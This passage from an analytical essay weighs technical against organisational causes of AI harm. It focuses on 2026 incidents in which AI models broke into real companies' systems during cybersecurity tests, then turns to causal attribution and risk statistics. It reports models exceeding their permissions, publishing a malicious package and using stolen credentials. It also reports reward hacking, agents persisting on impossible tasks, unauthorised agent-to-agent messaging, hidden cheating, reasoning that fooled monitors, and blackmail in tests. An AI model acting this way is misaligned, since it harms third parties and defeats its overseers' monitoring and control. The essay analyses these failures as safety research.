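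| Choice | Effect | How a developer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a penalty reach the written reasoning | More hidden cheating | OpenAI's warning, from March 2025 |
| Leaving loopholes in programming tests | The model exploits them | Ordinary checking |
| Rewarding cheating on narrow tasks | Worse behaviour elsewhere | Probably no way before the first experiments, but a developer can now test for it |
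| Using almost only conversations for safety training | Blackmail and sabotage by agents in tests | The gap was visible, and tests of agents revealed the behaviour |
| Leaving out the rewriting step | Misalignment of 19% instead of 1% | Only by trying it |
| The training of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unusual control over its written reasoning | No benchmark existed at release |

Google's penalty is the clearest organisational failure in the table. It was an accident, anyone training a model after March 2025 could have read the warning in the research, and checking what the penalty applied to would have caught the mistake. The exact figures were unpredictable, but nobody needed them to avoid the mistake.

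Anthropic's conversation-only training is harder to classify. The company was building models to act as agents, but its safety training contained almost no examples of agents, so a careful reviewer could have asked whether the training would carry over. That reviewer could hardly have predicted blackmail in particular, or known that training on advice about other people's dilemmas would correct it better than examples of the right behaviour. Conversation data had been good enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chat. Anthropic noticed the problem because it had begun to assess alignment during training, which it had not done for earlier model families. This good practice worked because a suitable test existed.

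The last row is different because there was no test to run. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any model since, but nobody knew this when it came out because researchers hadn't yet created the benchmark that measures it. A model with that ability might be able to keep signs of misbehaviour out of the text that its developers monitor. Nothing in Cheng's account suggests that the ability did any harm, but a conscientious company running every standard test would have missed this safety-relevant property.

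Someone could object that Google might have invented the benchmark itself. It wasn't impossible, only undone, and how much a company spends on looking for unknown problems is an organisational choice. Cheng also observes that Anthropic's public roadmap, which lists some of its highest-priority safety goals, contains no goal for alignment. (The company plainly does work on alignment, as *Teaching Claude Why* demonstrates, so the roadmap is weak evidence about its spending.)

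This is the best version of the socio-technical reply, and it is partly correct, since a company that spends more on research will usually discover more. But spending can't guarantee a working method. In research on looking inside models, for example, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers matched combinations of a model's artificial neurons to concepts, brought in tens of millions of dollars in funding. By 2024–2025, many of the matches had turned out to be much vaguer than they first appeared, and attempts to use them for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Some of the excitement about the field has since returned.

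A company can also foresee that a new model will have surprises without knowing what they will be, and Dobbe's argument about accepting an unspecified component applies here. The argument may be a good reason to delay a release or limit what the model can access. But it gives an engineer little help in preventing the failure itself, because expecting surprises doesn't identify which training examples to change. Delaying a release also doesn't remove all the danger, since models broke into real systems in 2026 while companies were still testing them.

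Published research makes more effects foreseeable. Google's mistake might have been an understandable experiment before anyone had studied what happens when a developer penalises a model's reasoning. A developer who made the same mistake in late 2026 would have to justify it despite OpenAI's warning and Google's figures.

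## What caused the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies later published long investigations, so we can ask whether the break-ins would have happened without each suspected cause.

In tests of this kind, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text called a flag. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. They therefore switch off the safeguards that would normally block hacking. They rely instead on isolation to keep the model away from real systems, but in both cases the isolation failed.

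### Anthropic's first diagnosis

OpenAI made the first public disclosure, on 21 July. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In all three, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

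- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target. It found a real company with almost the same name, broke in and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.
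- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down. It went looking for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company argued that the models had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise, since such tests often include realistic details. The newest of the three models had also stopped by itself. Anthropic listed several checks that it or Irregular could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading more of the transcripts.

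Even then, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in the lengths it went to when it searched for a phone number, and for money to pay for one, so that it could open an account. But the July incidents happened mainly because people gave the models false information and the models acted on it, which makes them a clear example for the socio-technical view.

### How experiments changed the diagnosis

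On 9 September Anthropic revised this account and said it now saw two forms of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. The company also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

The July diagnosis relied on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. The company now said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

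In one check, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence that the model had met during the incident, without seeing the rest of the record. The copies took 79% of these items to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way at the time. The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the copies lacked the earlier context, and a model that has been misinformed about its surroundings has some reason to read ambiguous evidence differently.

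Resampling avoids much of this difficulty. The researchers went back to a point in the record of an incident, edited the model's latest input, and let the model continue. They did this many times and used another model to check whether the harmful action still followed. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

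The researchers added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. In one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

The researchers ran similar experiments on the other two incidents.

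| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system | It acted about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Its rate of stopping fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | Inserted a statement that the target was real into its own reasoning | It stopped every time |
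| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged the real system in 67% of replays, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system forbidding access | It engaged the system in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | It stopped engaging the system altogether |

The results suggest that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real. It acted as if it had permission, rarely questioned this, and mostly held back once it was shown that permission was denied. Mythos 5 could write that real harm was possible and still continue, unless the evidence was unambiguous. That is a poor rule for a model with hacking skills, because real situations are rarely labelled as real. In 22% of replays, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to publish its package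 even after the explicit statement.

The 5.5% figure also undid the most hopeful part of the July account. When the researchers replayed the moment at which the research model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behaviour in the actual incident may have been luck. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point might still stop eventually. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

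1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

That would still allow many harmful actions before the model stopped. If a model that has reasoned its way to continuing once will do so again, the chances are not independent, and it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

In July the company had suggested that an easy organisational remedy, clearer instructions about which systems were in scope, would probably have kept the models off the internet. The researchers tested this in another experiment by inserting a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 record, near the harmful actions. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Clear instructions therefore help, but a model working on a task can stop following them within a few turns, and the whole run lasted more than 1,800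 actions.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools sometimes invent explanations. It found no attempt by any of the models to hide what they had done or to pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

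### Would a different model have stopped?

The two coal faces had the same machinery but were organised differently. Anthropic could do the reverse, keeping the incident the same and changing the model. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. (This test measured a single step in a different way, so its rates do not match the earlier ones.) The choice of model made a large difference, even with the same faulty environment and instructions.

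The replays did not always favour the newer model. When Opus 5 took over at the point where the research model began to attack its neighbours, it almost always attacked too. Replays also make a model continue another model's record, which may affect how it behaves.

Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that a model could attempt from the beginning. In one, the model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

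| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic presents the fall from roughly 80% to roughly 30% as an improvement but still concerning. However, the older Opus 4.7 did better than both of the newer models that had rates of 31% and 33%, so progress has not been steady. The figures suggest that something was unusually wrong with Mythos 5.

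These numbers are not forecasts, because the exercise was designed to draw out bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. A model that attacks what it correctly identifies as a simulation may be no danger to anyone, but Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were fake during the real incident, when it was wrong.

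The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that a model could not finish without probing the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to escape in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### A training decision behind the behaviour

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found a decision that probably made the bias worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included a few early exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned reward only by accepting failure. Staff left these exercises out of the other version because they were unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs,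 and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version for release.

Later experiments suggested that the decision was wrong. Researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model a broader set of alignment exercises. The copy then averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake caused by imperfect information.

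This technical cause resulted from an organisational decision, which the company made with limited technical knowledge because the tests available at the time gave little indication of how much the exercises would matter. A more cautious company might have kept the exercises anyway and accepted a less convenient model. But it would have been guessing, and it could have guessed wrong about another exercise that really did make the model worse.

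Anthropic's pre-release audits had also never tested models on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. The audits now cover these incidents, but the company says other gaps probably remain.

### Was the open connection enough to explain the harm?

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is almost certainly right, because a model with no connection cannot break into a distant company's systems. Anthropic now believes that the open connection exposed a second failure, in the models themselves.

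A related case supports the revision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the actions did not depend on a mistaken connection.

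The fourth incident points the other way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised it could not finish and tried to end the exercise, but a faulty setting in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried seven more times before the session ended, and in between it broke into a third party's machine. The model should have been more concerned about whose machine it was, but if it had been able to end the exercise, it would probably have done so long before the break-in. Replays with the research model give some support for this. When the researchers rewrote its instructions to let it give up without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

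The models' behaviour can also weaken an organisation's controls on them. Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Newer monitors, built to block escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

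### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was much larger. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

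The agents found a way to leave each other messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

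OpenAI's own account, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies four patterns of misalignment.

- **Reward hacking.** The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the available tools had become more common, and training had reinforced them.
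- **Persistence.** Agents rarely gave up, and some that reasoned for longer tried riskier things.
- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. It also increased over the course of a training run.
- **Adopting one another's goals.** One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was not part of its task, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

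Agents in the same tests, reading the same message board, could behave quite differently. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and left.

Anthropic tested the reward hacking explanation by running eight of its production models through a simplified simulation of the attack. None attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. The scenario was the same but the training differed, so this is fairly strong evidence that learning to reward hack can lead to this kind of attack. It does not prove that this happened in OpenAI's model.

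### The tasks nobody had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The difference is even greater per task. If agents discussed D tasks in all, the share of unsolved tasks that came up was 0.93D/198, and the share of the other 700 was 0.07D/700. The ratio between them is

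(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was thus nearly 50 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved.

Some of these tasks were probably very hard. Others were impossible because the weakness the agent had to use could not give it the access it needed. Wijk and colleagues explain that ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, and that it can be difficult to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. An agent with an impossible task had no honest way to succeed, and its training had made it unlikely to stop.

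The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had read about the test online and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. These agents spent days trying to get round this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so the work could not have raised their scores.

In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a pass they had not earned, but the accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly after information about how the scorer worked.

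The 198 tasks are hard to classify as either a technical or an organisational failure. Somebody at OpenAI could have noticed that a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, and given agents a safe way to report that they were stuck. But a test of a model's limits needs some tasks that earlier models could not do. OpenAI says it now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and rewards them for identifying such tasks, so it treats the persistence itself as a fault.

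### Warnings and missing monitors

OpenAI had several chances to intervene, and its technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left the first known message for other agents |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test need not stop |
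| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents |

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet people at the company had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June. In Leveson's terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the controllers who needed it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything.

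The delay may have affected what the model learned as well as the response to the incident. The research agents that rebuilt the board in July had been trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. If someone had escalated the May observations and closed both, the model would have had less opportunity to learn from either. OpenAI does not claim to know how much this exposure contributed.

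Monitoring was the other large gap. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It later ran its current system on the records and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There are good reasons to remove safeguards that block hacking when testing a model's ability to hack, but they do not apply to a monitor that only reads what the agents write, because it does not affect the test unless somebody decides to stop the run.

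OpenAI also examined how the models would have behaved with the system instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. In a test built after the incident, this set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than 100-fold. This is the most striking figure in favour of the organisational explanation, because the models themselves did not change.

A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough at this scale, because ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 10% of 20,000 agents would have tried to compromise something, and the production set-up cut this to 0.1%. That leaves 20 agents, and with a message board, one that succeeds can share the result with all the others. The hundredfold figure is also weak evidence of how well the set-up would work against a more persistent model.

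### What removing each cause would have changed

The evidence for these causes varies in strength. Some comes from experiments, some from running a monitor on old records, and some from reasoning about what removing a connection or stopping a test would have prevented.

| Incident | Cause | Evidence | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all four | Open internet connection (organisational) | The company traced the faulty configuration | No break-in |
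| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Biased reasoning and recklessness (technical) | Signs of a real system changed what it wrote but not what it did | Probably no malicious package; Opus 5 held back at the same point |
| Anthropic, research model | No way to give up (organisational), biased reasoning (technical) | It quit in every replay that offered an exit soon after its target disappeared | Probably an early end to the run |
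| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Unclear limits (organisational), failure to check permission (technical) | A note forbidding access stopped it | Probably no attack on the real company |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Broken exit (organisational) | It tried repeatedly to stop | Probably an early end to the run |
| OpenAI | Flaws in the isolation (technical and organisational) | OpenAI reconstructed the agents' route | No attack by that route |
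| OpenAI | Reward hacking and persistence (technical) | Both appeared in training; a model trained to cheat attacked in Anthropic's simulation | Probably a much smaller attack, or none |
| OpenAI | Unsolved tasks with no safe exit (organisational) | 93% of the tasks discussed came from this group | Far fewer agents looking for ways to cheat |
| OpenAI | No monitoring of these tests (organisational) | The current monitor flagged the old records | A warning more than a day before the breach |
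| OpenAI | Warnings not escalated (organisational) | Staff saw the board in May and June | A chance to stop before the attack |

Several rows of the table describe a change that would have been enough on its own to prevent an incident, so the causes cannot simply be divided into shares. A well-run organisation, meaning one that used every method known at the time, would very likely have avoided Anthropic's four break-ins, because checking whether a supposedly sealed test can reach the internet is routine. OpenAI's case is less clear because the company had tested its isolation, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI could have run monitors it already owned and acted on what its staff had seen.

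A properly sealed test would have prevented the harm but left in place a technical failure that could cause harm later. The organisation would still have had Mythos 5, with its habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence. The organisation probably would not have known about the habit, because its audits had missed it and containing the behaviour would not necessarily have drawn anyone's attention to it.

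The companies' remedies reflect both kinds of cause. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing for about a month, required its partners to use sealed and continuously monitored environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic has also expanded its alignment training. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests and training runs in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

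### Who gets to look for the root cause?

Nearly all the evidence above comes from the companies whose models and staff were involved. METR called for more independent scrutiny on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

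The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for what in training had caused the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain models with parts of the data removed, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take months.

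The investigation of the Hugging Face incident fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. They could say a good deal about how the agents behaved, but could not independently check why staff had let the tests continue. Most of the organisational findings, including the unflattering ones, come only from OpenAI.

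They also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, and gave much of that work to AI agents. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. Anthropic's monitor had also accepted Mythos 5's reasoning too readily.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. In the autumn, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reported that the work was under way. No findings had appeared on METR's list of updates by late November, but the list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so their absence is only weak evidence that none had been published.

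METR published two other reviews of Anthropic in the meantime, which are easy to confuse with this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that the company wrote in August. The other, a November study, was about the use of AI to speed up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

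OpenAI agreed in November to let METR and three other groups do further assessments. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access comparable to an employee's, including to the code that trains the models.

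## Can the risk be divided into a technical and an organisational share?

The 2026 break-ins had both technical and organisational causes, and in several cases removing either kind would probably have prevented the harm. People who call AI risk "mainly" technical or organisational still seem to have a proportion in mind, such as 70% organisational and 30% technical. Whether such a proportion exists depends first on what they mean by "mainly".

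### Three meanings of "mainly"

The "main cause" of harm could mean the most frequent cause, the one whose removal would prevent the most harm, or the one that is cheapest to remove. These can be three different causes. The table shows 100 harmful incidents involving an invented company's AI agents last year, each with a single cause.

| Cause | Incidents | Yearly loss | Cost of removing the cause |
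|---|---|---|---|
| Staff send out the agents' answers unchecked (organisational) | 70 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| The model sometimes deletes data when it gets stuck (technical) | 10 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| An old test account lets agents change customers' payments (organisational) | 20 | $200,000 | $500 |

Unchecked answers cause the most incidents, the model's habit causes the largest losses, and the old account is the cheapest to remove. People who count incidents or look for the cheapest repair will therefore call the company's problem mainly organisational, while those who add up the losses will call it mainly technical.

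The cheapest repair also depends on who is paying. This company would need five years to recover the $5 million. If the developer sells the same model to 1,000 companies with the same problem, one repair prevents losses of $1 billion a year. Research can also change the price. Kutasov and colleagues made one model behave much better by training it on a fairly small set of text, but no company could have bought that repair until someone discovered that it worked.

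Some of the disagreement between the two sides probably comes from these different meanings. Shafiabady's claim that governance failures are "rarely caused by technological limits" is about frequency. Technical safety researchers often worry about rare events with enormous losses, so they care more about how much harm a repair would prevent. A regulator with a small budget may reasonably start with cheap repairs.

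### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

The invented company was an easy case because each incident had only one cause. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the problem with harder cases in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which criticised attempts to divide human traits into genetic and environmental shares. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

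Analysis of variance is a statistical method that divides the differences in a result among the factors that vary. Lewontin objected that the shares depend on how common each factor is in the population studied, so they do not measure how strongly each factor acts.

A hacking test with either an open or an isolated network, and either an older or a newer model, shows the problem. The 80% and 30% below are rounded from Anthropic's simulated exercise after the break-ins, and the zeros follow from assuming that isolation works perfectly.

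| Chance of severe harm | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Open network | 80% | 30% |
| Isolated network | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the model makes a 50-point difference on an open network and none on an isolated one. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one cause depends on the other.

Let q be the share of an industry's tests that have an open network, and let older and newer models be equally common. The average gap between open and isolated tests is 55 points, and the average gap between older and newer models is 50q points. The variance, a standard measure of how much the results differ, has three parts:

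Network: q(1 − q) × 55²

Model: ¼ × (50q)²

Combination: ¼ × q(1 − q) × 50²

The last part is the variation that neither factor explains by itself. Dividing each part by the total gives these shares, which may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding:

| Tests with an open network | Network | Model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| 90% | 33% | 61% | 7% |

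The models and networks are identical in all three rows, but a statistician would call the problem overwhelmingly organisational in an industry that isolates most of its tests and mainly technical in one that seldom does. If every network were open, the model would explain all the variation. As the first industry's isolation improved, the model's share would shrink almost to nothing, although the older model would be just as dangerous whenever somebody left a connection open.

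### Dividing the credit between two repairs

We could also try to divide the risk by measuring how much harm each repair prevents. Starting from an open network and the older model, isolating the network prevents all 80 points of harm, and replacing the model prevents 50. These figures add up to 130 points, more than the total harm, because either repair would stop many of the same attacks.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the gains when people achieve something together. Applying it here means making the repairs in each possible order, recording how much each repair adds, and averaging that amount across all the orders.

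| Order of repair | Points prevented by isolation | Points prevented by the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation first | 80 | 0 |
| Newer model first | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 55 | 25 |

The credits now add up to 80, which would make the risk 69% organisational and 31% technical, but each share depends on how well the other repair works. If the newer model's harm rate were 0% instead of 30%, either repair would prevent all the harm, and each would get 40 points. Isolation would work exactly as before, but its credit would fall by 15 points because the other repair had improved.

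Isolation might also be imperfect, as it was when OpenAI's agents found a way out. If isolation only halved the harm, the rates on an isolated network would be 40% with the older model and 15% with the newer one. Isolation would then account for 27.5 points of the reduction and the newer model for 37.5, which would make the problem mainly technical.

The shares also depend on which repairs are listed. In the earlier case, either isolation or the newer model would stop every attack. If the list also includes a live monitor that would do the same, each of the three repairs gets a third of the credit. Two of them are organisational, so the organisational share rises from half to two-thirds only because someone thought of another safeguard.

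Averaging over the orders is a reasonable way to divide a profit among partners with equal claims. It is less suited to a company choosing what to do next, because the company may be able to seal a network in an afternoon but need months to train a model. That company would do better to keep the original four harm rates. The company can see from them that the newer model adds no protection while isolation holds but cuts the harm rate from 80% to 30% if isolation fails, which a single percentage for each cause would hide.

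### How people pick out "the" cause

People often name a single cause even when they know there were several. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied this habit in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A fire needs oxygen, but people normally say a dropped cigarette caused it, because oxygen is always present. If the fire broke out in a laboratory that excludes oxygen, they might say an oxygen leak caused it. Hart and Honoré also described a famine that a farmer blames on drought and an international food authority blames on the government for not building up reserves, though both can be right about the facts.

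Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that people tend to pick out as the cause whatever departs from a norm, which may be what usually happens or what is supposed to happen. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch it. People blame the other wire, although the short circuit needed both. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal factor is often the best one to change.

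It also helps explain why engineers and managers can agree on every detail of an incident and still name different causes. An engineer who considers internet access normal for a computer will notice that the model attacked a stranger, while a security manager who expects a model to hack in a hacking test will notice that somebody left the connection open.

New comparisons can change what seems normal. After Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 held back where Mythos 5 usually went ahead, it became harder to see the older model's behaviour as an ordinary response to false instructions. Conversely, if most models behaved as Mythos 5 did, people might stop naming that behaviour as a cause and blame only the operators who failed to expect it, even though the models would be no safer.

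Hart and Honoré observed that when someone intentionally uses an opportunity to do harm, people usually call that act the cause and treat whatever provided the opportunity as a background condition. In a deepfake fraud, most people would therefore name the fraudster as the cause, rather than the model's ability to imitate a voice or the developer's decision to release it. This matters a great deal for the published counts, because fraud makes up so much of what they record.

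### Counts of risks and incidents

The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from existing lists and labels each one as caused by AI, by humans or by something else. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*, and attributed more of them to AI than to humans. The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and the two shares are now nearly equal (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of actual events, has the same kind of labels for 988 incidents.

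| | AI | Human | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued risks, 2024 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Catalogued risks, March 2026 | 42% | 38% | 21% |
| Reported incidents | 71% | 28% | 1% |

The first two rows are counts of risks that experts have written down, whether or not they have ever happened. Severity isn't weighted, so a million deaths and a plagiarised essay can each be one entry. The balance also depends on how finely each document divides its subject. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine documents added in April 2025 brought in about 600 risks, while nine added that December brought in about 200. The gap between AI and humans may therefore have narrowed more because of which documents the researchers added than because of any change in the danger.

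The labels don't match the distinction between technical and organisational causes either. "Human" covers both a negligent hospital and a lone fraudster, though only the hospital is an organisation. It also covers a developer's choice of poor training data, while "AI" covers a model's harmful output, so a model that produces racist text because of poor data fits both labels. Some of the labels in the incident database look odd for this reason. It marks 416 incidents as intentional but lists only 281 with a human as the main cause and eight under "other", so at least 127 intentional incidents must have AI as the main cause. Many of these may be deepfakes, in which the software worked as somebody wanted.

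Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI together, and that their labels simplify this. Yet they also suggest that regulators could address the human risks by requiring training and the AI risks by setting technical standards. Here they treat the two percentages as separate sets of problems, though their own caveat is a good reason to doubt that the sets are separate.

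Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, avoided some of this difficulty by letting an incident have several causes. They read reports of 499 incidents from two public databases, including the AI Incident Database, and sorted the failures by the stage at which they arose.

| Stage of the failure | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% |
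| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% |
| Design | 112 | 22% |
| Release | 9 | 2% |

The 301 failures in use support the view that the danger lies outside the model less strongly than they appear to, because 198 of them were malicious, mostly deepfakes made to deceive, defraud or humiliate people. Without those, 103 incidents with a failure in use remain, slightly fewer than those with a failure in development. The comparison is rough, since some malicious users also exploited weaknesses that developers had left in their models.

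The labelling instructions probably also favoured use. Li and colleagues recorded the technical or user problem that contributed most directly to the harm. Use comes last in the sequence of events, so it is nearly always closer to the harm than an earlier decision about training data.

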